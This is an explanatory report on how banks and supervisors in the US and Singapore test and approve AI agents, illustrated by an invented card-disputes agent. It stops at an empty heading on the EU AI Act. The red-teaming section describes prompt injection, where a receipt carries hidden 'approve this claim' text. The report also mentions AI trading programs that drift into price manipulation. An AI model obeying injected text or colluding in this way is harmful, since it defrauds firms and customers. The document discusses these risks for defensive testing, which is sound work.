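# Testing and approving AI agents in financial services before they go live

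## What is approved before an AI agent goes live

Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms normally require someone in the firm to approve software, based on evidence, before it makes decisions about customers' money. Banks have long used model risk management for their quantitative models, which means documenting the models, having independent staff validate them, and monitoring them in use. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model, plans its own steps and acts through tools such as databases and payment systems. AI agents need approval too, but model risk management doesn't fit them well because they act as well as calculate. The firm normally gives the approval, and supervisors, the public authorities that examine financial firms, assess whether the evidence for it was good enough.

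Many UK financial firms use AI agents, but few give them much authority. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of those firms, 80% had deployed agents and 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

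### From advice to action

A credit-scoring model takes an applicant's data and returns a number, such as an estimated probability of default. A loan officer reads the number and decides whether to lend. If the number is wrong, the officer may notice before it affects the applicant. An autonomous decision system makes decisions or carries them out without a person approving each one, which removes that chance to catch the error.

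This definition does not depend on how advanced the software is. A lender that uses an old scorecard to automatically approve every applicant above a cut-off already runs an autonomous decision system. An AI agent differs from the scorecard in that nobody writes out its steps in advance. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, defines agentic AI in similar terms, as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and pursue complex goals independently. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and in its 2026 consultation the FSB asked respondents whether the definitions in its glossary were clear.

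Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, said electronic trading technology developed in three phases. It first supplied inputs to human decisions, then worked as a co-pilot, and finally executed trades as an agent. Hsu expected banks' use of AI to follow the same path and wanted effective controls between phases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

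Some parts of finance have moved further than others from models that advise to agents that act. In lending, a model might estimate default risk, while an agent could also ask for missing payslips, set the loan amount and issue the offer. In business payments, a model might flag an invoice as a likely duplicate, while an agent would hold that invoice and pay the others. An insurer can use a model to estimate a repair bill from photographs and leave the settlement to a claims handler, or it can let an agent settle small claims and send the money. Card fraud software has long acted on its own assessments because it has to accept or decline a payment while the customer waits at the till. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report on generative and agentic AI by the trade body techUK, documents live deployments in fraud, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments, though a person may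 still make the decision in a live deployment.

In trading, algorithms have placed orders without individual approval for decades, yet JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. The report also describes a Wharton simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated could drift into manipulating prices by responding to one another's moves. A firm that tested one such program alone would probably miss this behavior.

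When an AI system acts rather than advises, a firm has to test different things. A validator can check a scoring model by comparing its past predictions with what later happened. For an agent that makes payments, the validator must test both its judgement and whether it sends the right amount to the right account only once. Posting a credit twice costs the bank money, unlike computing a score twice. The FSB wrote in its June 2026 consultation report that risks from agents "can materialise at great speed" and that people may find the resulting actions difficult or impossible to undo (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026).

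### An invented example: the disputes agent

In this invented example, a retail bank wants an AI agent to handle disputed card payments. All figures about the bank and the agent are also invented.

Customers may dispute a payment because they do not recognise it or the goods never arrived, for example. The agent reads the customer's message, the transaction record and any reply from the merchant. It credits the customer's account, refuses the claim or passes the case to staff. It handles 2,000 cases a day and may credit up to $500 per case without staff approval.

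The $500 limit is the kind of trigger the FSB called for in October 2026. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune, describes these as clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Above the limit, the bank has a human in the loop, who reviews and approves the action before it happens. Below it, the bank can at most have a human on the loop, who watches the agent at work and has the authority and the practical means to step in.

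The limit also caps how much the bank can lose by wrongly crediting customers. If the agent wrongly credited $500 in all 2,000 cases, the bank would pay out $1 million in a day. Nobody expects that, but a fault in the instructions or a successful attack could affect many cases before anyone noticed. The limit doesn't protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. They bear the loss themselves, so the bank has to test refusals as carefully as credits.

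This agent is ambitious by the standards of the UK survey because it approves customer outcomes, which puts it among the uses that at most 9% of firms had or planned.

### The whole system is the thing approved

It would be natural for the bank to speak of approving "the model". But the language model cannot credit anyone until the bank surrounds it with other things, and each of them affects what can go wrong. The system under approval is the whole that goes live. For the disputes agent it consists of:

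- the model version, one dated release of a language model that the bank rents from its developer;
- the instructions, which set out the bank's dispute policy and how the agent should apply it;
- the tools, with which the agent searches transactions, opens uploaded documents, posts credits and writes to customers;
- the permissions, including the $500 limit and a rule that a credit can go only to the account that made the disputed payment;
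- the data, meaning transaction records, past cases and the documents that customers and merchants send in;
- the human checks, in which staff decide the larger credits and review a sample of the smaller ones;
- the fallback, a switch that stops the agent and sends its cases to a queue for staff.

Permissions deserve particular attention because a firm can change them in a minute, and the change may matter more than a new model. The OCC says in its November 2026 framework for bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The drafting model may make more and stranger mistakes, but an employee reads the draft before anyone acts on it.

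At the invented bank, too, the agent's permissions can easily matter more than the model it uses. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its cases wrong, or 40 a day. If every error were a wrongful credit at the $500 limit, the bank would lose $20,000 a day. A better model that halves the error rate would cut this to $10,000. But if the bank also raised the limit to $5,000, the remaining 20 daily errors could cost up to $100,000. The true figure would depend on how many disputes exceed $500. Letting the agent choose which account receives a credit would be riskier still, even at the same limit, because a fraudster who fooled the agent could have the money sent anywhere.

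The model's quality still matters. With the same permissions, a more capable model may make fewer errors, but it may also combine its tools in ways nobody planned. In its response to the FSB's consultation, JPMorgan Chase listed multi-step behaviour that is difficult to monitor among the risks of agents, along with unauthorised or erroneous actions, exposure of sensitive data and disruption to connected systems. Most of these risks depend on more than the model; an agent cannot expose customer records, for example, if it has no access to them.

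Ramasamy, who responded to the same consultation as an individual, went further and argued that the unit of risk is the hand-off between agents, where information and accountability get lost. Ramasamy says banks usually miss this because they inventory and validate models one at a time. The argument is strongest for chains of several agents, but the disputes agent, which works alone, also hands cases to staff. If its summary of a $900 dispute leaves out the merchant's proof of delivery, the employee who approves the credit provides no real check.

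The bank therefore needs a written description of what it is approving. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the OCC suggests the description include ("super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI). The list includes what the system is and is not for, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, which actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The OCC's framework does not bind banks, but without such a description a tester cannot tell a fault from an intended feature. The bank can also compare later versions with the description. A change is material if earlier test results no longer support the approval. A new model release, a new tool or a higher limit may be material.

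### How a firm gathers the evidence

Before testing starts, the firm assigns the use a risk tier based on how much harm a failure could do. The tier determines how much testing the use needs. The firm also writes down acceptance criteria before testing, which are the measurable conditions the system must meet to go live. Some of these are hard stops, meaning that a system that fails even one does not go live, however good its other results are. For example, the disputes bank might set a hard stop that the agent must never post a credit above $500 without approval.

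Functional tests then show whether the system does its assigned job correctly under expected conditions. Testers give the disputes agent cases with known answers and compare what it does with what it should have done. Stress tests expose the system to extreme inputs, heavy volumes or the failure of something it depends on, such as a transaction database that stops responding halfway through a case. (They have nothing to do with the exercises of the same name in which supervisors test banks' capital.)

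In red-teaming, people or software try to make the system fail or do harm. One common method against agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a message or document so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a dishonest customer might upload a receipt with "approve this claim" written in tiny print. Testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the system does the forbidden thing.

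The final tests use real cases. In shadow running, the system works on live cases but its decisions have no effect, and the bank can compare them with what its staff decided. A limited live trial lets the decisions take effect within caps on volume, value or customers. The disputes agent might begin with 50 cases a day and a $50 limit. If the results remain good, a named person gives sign-off, a recorded approval that lists the evidence relied on and any conditions.

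### Who builds, who challenges and who audits

Financial firms commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first is the business that owns the activity, which at the invented bank is the card disputes department. Its head wants the agent, pays for it and answers for what it does. The second line is risk management and compliance, which sets the standards and challenges the first line's evidence. It also usually handles independent validation, in which people who did not build the system review it and its tests, and can block it. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board. It checks whether the other two lines followed the firm's rules but does not approve the agent.

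The separation exists because the people who build a system have reasons to see it succeed and tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. It also takes time. After roundtables in late 2025, the Bank of England recorded that cautious second-line functions and traditional validation methods were slowing firms' AI projects, according to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026). Some of that delay is the time the second line needs to do its work. But validators who know how to check a credit score against past defaults may have no ready method for checking an agent that takes different steps in each case, and being more cautious does not solve that problem.

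### Approval testing and laboratory evaluation

Developers and researchers also test language models, often extensively, and publish the results. They run these laboratory evaluations under standard conditions that are not tied to any one firm's use, so the results don't establish whether the bank should approve an agent for its own purpose.

| | Laboratory evaluation | Approval testing |
|---|---|---|
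| Purpose | Measure what a model can do, or compare it with others | Decide whether one system may do one job |
| Object | A model, sometimes with standard tools | The whole system under approval |
| Environment | Standard tasks, the same for every model | The firm's own cases, policies and connected systems, at first in copies and later live |
| Threshold | Often none beyond a score or a rank | Acceptance criteria that the firm fixed before testing, with hard stops among them |
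| Who decides | The developer or the researchers | A named person in the firm, after independent validation |
| How long the result holds | For that model version under those conditions | Until a material change, or until the sign-off expires |

Laboratory results can still save the bank work. If a model often misreads long documents in a developer's tests, the bank may drop it before building anything. A high score is a much weaker reason to approve a model, because no outside laboratory has tested it with the bank's own credit-posting tool or dispute policy. Two banks could rightly reach opposite decisions about the same model if one caps credits at $500 and can reverse them overnight, while the other has no cap and nobody monitoring the credits.

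## What United States supervisors look for

Banks in the United States generally do not need a supervisor's permission to deploy an AI agent. Examiners, who inspect banks for the supervisors, can still ask how a bank decided that its agent was ready. For much of 2026 they had no federal guidance written for that question. In April the federal banking agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance that banks had based their model approval on, and left agents out of its replacement. The OCC published a framework for its examiners in November. None of these documents sets a test that an agent must pass, so much depends on the examiner's judgement.

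Three federal agencies supervise banks. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. State agencies also supervise the banks they charter.

### How independent validation became the norm

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk management in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. Earlier publications had concentrated on validation, and SR 11-7 also covered how banks should develop, use and govern their models. In it, the Federal Reserve warned banks about decisions based on models "that are incorrect or misused". A bank could therefore run into problems even with a sound model if it used the model for a purpose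 it was not built for.

The OCC (2011) described validation as having three elements: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. For a credit-scoring model, a validator would first check whether the method and data suit the purpose. Once the model was in use, the bank would monitor whether new applicants still resembled the people in the original data and compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

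The OCC also called "effective challenge" a central principle. SR 11-7 defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to recognise them and enough standing in the bank that the developers have to respond. Today's independent validation at banks largely comes from this principle.

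Some of what supervisors look for is easy to apply to the disputes agent. People who did not build the agent can challenge it and compare its refusals with what experienced staff would have decided. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess. A validator can read a scorecard's formula and ask why income counts for more than age of account, but the language model that the bank rents has no such formula, and its developer may not disclose its training data.

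### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It still covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models.

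The agencies also narrowed the guidance in other ways. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may find it relevant. They now define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that isn't based on such theories.

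The new boundary can divide a single bank process. Suppose the disputes agent uses a machine-learning model to score each claim for fraud. The guidance covers the model but not the agent that acts on its scores. If the bank replaced the agent with a plain program that credited every claim under $20, the guidance wouldn't cover that program either, because it only follows rules. In both cases, the software that can move money falls outside the guidance.

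The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to gather evidence and views from the public before deciding whether to write anything. Nearly three months later, on 9 July, a commentary by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned.

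### Examiners began asking anyway

Three unnamed sources told The Daily Record (2026) that by June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. The examiners wanted banks to map where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about vendors and their subcontractors, the protection of client data, human oversight, plans for failures, and whether the bank had a "kill switch" to stop a system. One source said AI came up in every bank examination.

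These questions cover much of what a bank would need to settle before a launch anyway. The disputes bank could answer the kill switch question by describing its fallback. An examiner might then ask when the bank last tested the switch and how many staff were free to take on 2,000 cases a day.

The OCC warned in its half-yearly risk report that AI was changing the cyber threats to banks, since criminals could use it to commit fraud and to launch faster, more sophisticated attacks. In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin took the report as a sign that AI governance guidance was coming.

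State supervisors published their guide first. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had set out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could reach far more institutions than anything from the OCC. However, the four largest US banks have national charters and answer to the OCC.

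### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The OCC took this term for AI from an executive order published a month earlier. The term covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary fraud-scoring model therefore counts as super intelligence, but the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems and refers examiners to the April guidance for other systems.

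The framework has sixteen components, which range from privacy to internal audit. Several bear directly on the decision to go live.

**Permitted use.** A bank may describe the agent's purpose and permissions in writing before deployment, and again after a material change. According to Morrison Foerster, the bank's inventory of AI systems may link this description to the agent's owner, model origin, degree of autonomy, and monitoring and continuity arrangements. An examiner could then look up the disputes agent, see that the head of card disputes is its named owner, and check whether the $500 limit in the description matches the limit in the payment system.

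**Risk classification.** A bank may also assess each use before deployment and after material changes. The factors that the OCC suggests include:

- the consequences of the decision, its financial and customer impact, and whether the bank can reverse it;
- the agent's autonomy and the scope of its permissions;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- how well anyone can explain the results;
- where the model came from;
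- which other systems depend on it, or it on them.

The same agent can score differently on the same factor depending on what it does. The bank that uses an agent for disputes can usually reverse a wrongful credit until the customer spends the money, but it may not learn of a wrongful refusal unless the customer complains. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers and defines each tier, though banks can set their own.

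**Approval.** The OCC suggests that someone hold approval authority "at meaningful lifecycle gates", points where a project stops until that person lets it continue. The disputes bank might place gates before shadow running, the limited live trial and full use, and before any increase in the $500 limit. The board and senior management may identify the executives who are accountable for each use.

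**Testing and validation.** The appropriate scope, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC also considers that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for agents, and that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change quickly, depend on outside suppliers or give different results for the same input. If the disputes agent can credit a claim on one run and refuse the identical claim on the next, the bank learns little from testing each case once. And if the developer updates the rented model every few weeks, the bank has to test far more often than it would for a credit score it rebuilds every few years.

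The framework still includes independent validation, but how much is needed depends on the use. The OCC says that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more of it, along with tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and stronger arrangements for failure. By this reasoning, the bank could let the disputes team check an agent that only summarises cases for staff, but would want people outside that team to test the agent that credits accounts.

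**Evidence that the controls work.** The OCC treats testing as part of assurance, along with documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge. It describes assurance as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". This shifts some attention from the agent's answers to the limits on what it can do. A bank could show that its agent decides 98% of disputes correctly and still have no evidence that the payment system would reject a $5,000 credit.

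For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may likewise document and test its recovery plans, covering how it would detect a failure, contain it, keep the service running and correct its effects. If a faulty instruction made the disputes agent refuse every claim about undelivered goods, the bank would have to notice the rise in refusals, stop the agent, move its cases to staff and restore the earlier instructions. It would also have to find and pay the customers the agent had wrongly refused. Banks can easily forget that step in a drill because the system is already working again by then.

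**Monitoring of rare events.** The OCC asks examiners to consider average performance and also low-frequency events that could cause material harm. Testing before launch can easily miss such events. Suppose the agent shows one customer's records to another in one case out of 10,000. At 2,000 cases a day, this would happen about once every five days, but a test of 1,000 cases would have roughly a 90% chance of missing it. An approval based on that test would therefore need to be supported by monitoring after launch.

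The OCC tells examiners to treat problems with AI as part of the existing risk categories, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than as a separate kind of risk. For example, wrongful credits from the disputes agent would be an operational loss, and unlawful refusals would be a compliance failure.

### What force the documents have

Throughout the framework, the OCC uses "may" to describe actions that are optional for banks. The framework sets no supervisory expectations and contains no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that it still gives insight into what OCC examiners may consider.

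In SR 26-2, the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance. Supervisory criticism often takes the form of a "matter requiring attention", a confidential notice of a deficiency that the bank has to correct. But a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

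An examiner therefore cannot fault the disputes bank merely because its tests differ from those in either document. If the bank let the agent credit accounts with hardly any testing and lost a large sum, the examiner could treat that as an unsafe practice. Nobody has published how much testing is enough for the wide range of cases between these two.

Customer protection laws apply even to matters the guidance doesn't cover. Under Regulation E, a federal rule, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate a report of an unauthorised debit card payment. For a debit card purchase, it can take up to 90 days if it provisionally credits the customer within those ten business days. If the agent left such claims in a queue for a month without a credit, the bank would break the rule, and an examiner could cite the violation without any guidance on AI. The bank should test for this before launch,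 for instance by giving the agent claims that are close to the deadline.

It is unclear how readily examiners will criticise weak testing. In February the head of the OCC told banks that the agency was reviewing its outstanding matters requiring attention. It would focus on material harm, risks to a bank's financial condition and losses to the deposit insurance fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). An agent that wrongly refuses small claims could hurt thousands of customers without threatening the bank's finances. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap policies that set a higher threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI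 Cyber Risks*.

### Brokers and the Treasury's framework

Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. One of these binding rules requires every firm to maintain a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, so a broker that let an untested agent deal with clients could break that rule.

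FINRA addressed AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It is concerned about agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and about chains of steps that nobody can trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where a person should step in, what agents may access, how to log their actions and how to restrict them. For generative AI generally, it recommends testing privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, but leaves each firm to decide what counts as a pass. The SEC's market access rule, by contrast, requires specific controls on orders that brokers send to exchanges.

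The Treasury published its voluntary *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* in February 2026. It adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, and contains 230 control objectives, though fewer apply to firms that have only begun to use AI. Under NIST's framework, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, then decide whether to go ahead with deployment. The disputes bank's sequence of tests and sign-off is similar, but again the firm has to decide what counts as reliable enough.

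### Whether the United States needs more than this

The OCC's position is, in effect, that examiners already have the tools they need. Banks must operate safely and obey the law whatever technology they use, and examiners can assess an agent under existing categories. A practical argument for this is that a detailed test standard written in early 2026 might already be out of date, and a bank that had to satisfy it could end up testing for last year's failures.

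In an interview, *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*, Hsu, who led the OCC until early 2025, argues that banks cannot simply force AI into categories such as model risk, software or third-party risk. Hsu also thinks that banks and their regulators now run a risk by moving too slowly. Dividing AI into these categories could leave gaps in testing. If a vendor's model update made the disputes agent refuse valid claims, the vendor team, the model validators and the compliance staff could each assume that one of the others had tested for it. The OCC acknowledges that AI can affect several categories at once and says the framework may help identify how risk passes between them, but someone at the bank still has to test the whole system.

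Other critics accept that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but object to what followed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit but took a risk by not replacing it. Examiners would still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents, and who challenges them. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise argues that banks must still address these risks when regulators avoid the subject.

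The first of these writers also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The writer infers that supervisors fully expected banks to follow it, even though it was labeled guidance, but probably reads too much into the finding. The Act defines "rule" broadly to decide what agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can meet that definition without binding any bank. The worry about exposure is better founded. The OCC's framework now gives banks a good idea of the questions to expect, but only OCC examiners are guided by it, and a bank still cannot tell from it when it has done enough.

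The vendor Roval AI raises a more basic objection in its blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, arguing that validation in the style of SR 11-7 cannot work for agents at all. Banks validate models by asking whether an estimate is accurate, the company says, but agents produce actions, so the bank should ask whether "this action [is] authorized, reversible and bounded". The company adds that the April guidance does not account for tools, although an agent may call fifteen outside programs and write to two databases in one task.

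Tests before launch can still justify an approval, even though the agent may later take a path that nobody tried, because some of what the bank needs to know does not depend on the path. The disputes bank can establish before launch that its payment system rejects a credit of $501 whatever the agent does beforehand. But it can only estimate, from the cases it tried, how reliably the agent will judge a merchant's evidence, and that estimate holds only for the model version it tested.

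## What supervisors elsewhere and international bodies expect

If the invented bank also wanted to launch its disputes agent in Singapore, Frankfurt and London, it would need different evidence in each place. Singapore's supervisor has published expectations for every kind of AI, including agents, and gives firms until October 2028 to meet all of them. The European Union has binding rules on testing, but they cover only a few financial uses, which don't include card disputes. British supervisors rely on a model risk standard from 2023 and on general rules about how firms treat customers. None of these authorities routinely tests agents before launch, so the bank would still have to judge its own evidence.

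### Singapore's Guidelines and when they apply

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations. Firms should make clear who is accountable for overseeing AI risks, manage those risks across the AI life cycle, manage risks from third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

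A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS may take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. That gives the Guidelines more weight than the OCC's framework, which sets no supervisory expectations.

The MAS Guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua, but the expectations on testing probably apply a year later. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from that first date and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first date covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers life-cycle controls and capabilities. MAS put testing among the life-cycle controls in its draft.

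A bank that launched the disputes agent in early 2028 would therefore need accountable managers and a working method for identifying and rating its AI uses, but MAS would not yet expect the full set of tests. The bank would gain little by delaying those tests, because the agent would have to meet the later expectations within months, and staff cannot easily recreate evidence they failed to keep at launch, such as results for a model version the developer has since retired.

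The second date is the clearest change since the consultation, in which MAS proposed a single twelve-month transition. MAS kept the overall structure. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), Mondo Visione's reprint of the MAS announcement, shows that the draft already covered oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls, and the skills and capacity firms need to use AI.

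### The evidence MAS wants before deployment

In the November 2025 draft, MAS asked for testing in proportion to the risk, reproducible results, and an independent review and a security review before deployment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Firms should take the exact wording from the final Guidelines, but the draft shows what kind of evidence MAS wants.

The draft had firms rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The disputes agent would rate high on reliance, because it issues credits below $500 without anyone's approval. The bank would have to test it much more thoroughly than an agent that drafts internal notes.

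A language model's answers vary between runs, so the bank probably cannot promise that a validator who reruns one case will see the same decision. But it can keep the model version, instructions, case files and each tool's replies, so that a validator can rerun a thousand cases and check whether the agent credits and refuses about as many as before.

The agent would need to pass both reviews because they check for different faults. An independent reviewer might find that the agent decides disputes well, while a security reviewer finds that its database login gives it access to all the bank's customer records.

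MAS has been more specific about individual tests in earlier work. In 2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published what it saw as the *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024), adding that the good practices should generally apply to other financial institutions too. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* summarises the tests in that review:

- sensitivity analysis, in which testers change an input slightly and see how far the result moves;
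- sub-population assessments, which compare results between groups of customers;
- stress testing;
- fairness assessments;
- adversarial simulations, in which testers play the attacker.

The review also covers performance thresholds, checks before deployment and monitoring for drift, meaning gradual change in the data or the model's results. For the disputes agent, a sensitivity test could be as simple as rewording a complaint from "the parcel never came" to "I did not receive my order". If the agent grants a credit for one wording and refuses it for the other, the bank has found a fault that could easily go unnoticed in an average accuracy figure. A sub-population test might show that the agent refuses more valid claims from customers who write in Malay than from those who write in English.

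Firms also answer for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) reports that, under the draft, firms would test third-party AI on their own data and do extra testing where the vendor disclosed too little. If the model's developer published results only for English, the bank would have to collect Malay complaints from its own files and test the model on them.

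The industry's main worry was how much of the draft would apply to minor uses. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents securities firms in the region, strongly supported MAS's aims but objected that the draft did not apply proportionality consistently across the life-cycle controls (ASIFMA, 2026). A firm could rate a use as low-risk and still be unsure whether it had to apply every control in full.

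MAS said respondents had expressed "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach. It made proportionality one of the four key expectations and told firms to work out how best to meet these expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. This answers the objection in principle but shifts the difficulty to the firm, which must be able to explain to MAS why it tested a particular use less.

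### Singapore's advice on agents

The Guidelines cover agents. According to Tan, MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance on agentic AI would be useful. In the meantime, firms in Singapore can draw on several voluntary documents.

The most specific advice on testing comes from outside financial supervision. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates media and promotes digital technology, published a general governance framework for agents in January 2026. Its later *Response to Consultation*, written for the FSB's consultation, condenses some of its thinking on testing. It recommends testing an agent's entire workflow, including its reasoning and use of tools, as well as the final output. The disputes agent might open a stranger's account by mistake and still credit the right customer with the right amount, so a tester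 who looked only at the credit would pass it.

IMDA also wants firms to test agents individually and together, because agents may compete with one another and an attacker who takes over one may affect the rest. The disputes agent works alone for now. If the bank added a second agent to collect evidence from merchants, a dishonest merchant could influence the credit decision by misleading that agent, without contacting the disputes agent.

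Test conditions should also be as close to live use as possible. IMDA recognises that this is difficult. An agent connected to the real payment system can move real money during a test, but one connected to a poor copy may behave differently once it goes live. The agency advises firms to weigh realism against the risk of giving an agent early access to tools that affect the real world. The bank could build a copy of the payment system that accepts, rejects and delays credits exactly as the real one does but holds no money.

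IMDA suggests expanding an agent's use gradually after testing, by user group, tool access or risk tier. Where staff have to approve an action, it proposes short requests that give the main risk factors and a confidence score. The score needs testing too, because if the agent reports 95% confidence in cases it gets wrong a third of the time, staff will approve bad loans faster than they would without a score.

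IMDA also lists unfair treatment as a possible failure. Limits on an agent's authority cannot catch it, because an agent can treat people unfairly while following the prescribed steps and staying within its permissions. For example, the disputes agent could refuse older customers' claims more often because those customers describe events less precisely. No single refusal would break a rule, so the bank would find the pattern only by comparing refusal rates between groups.

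MAS and a group of firms take a different approach in their July 2026 white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out, to help keep the action within set mandates and risk limits. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have tried SAFR in payments and treasury operations, wealth management and compliance reviews, and client engagement and advice.

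A checkpoint makes part of the approval easier, because the bank can test it separately from the language model. The bank can send the checkpoint thousands of forbidden credits and confirm that none gets through. The agent's judgement would still need its own tests.

According to Fintech News Singapore, when MAS was asked whether SAFR could become mandatory, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, replied that MAS would keep working with the industry on good practices while reviewing its supervisory expectations. MAS made no commitment and gave no timeline.

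Two handbooks from March 2026 help firms put the general expectations into practice. The first came out of Project MindForge, in which MAS worked with 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) says the toolkit covers traditional, generative and agentic AI. Its handbook has four parts, on scope and oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and what it calls enablers. It is practical guidance for firms organising their own testing, so the headline in the trade publication QA Financial, *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark*, overstates its role. Case studies from participating firms accompany the handbook, and a bank can use them to compare its methods with those of its peers.

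The Association of Banks in Singapore published the second, on guardrails for generative AI, four days later, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Guardrails are controls around a model, often filters that block certain inputs or outputs. A bank that relies on them has to test whether they block too little or too much. For example, a filter meant to remove card numbers from customers' messages might miss some, which exposes data, or it might remove order numbers that the agent needs to trace a parcel.

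### The European Union's AI Act

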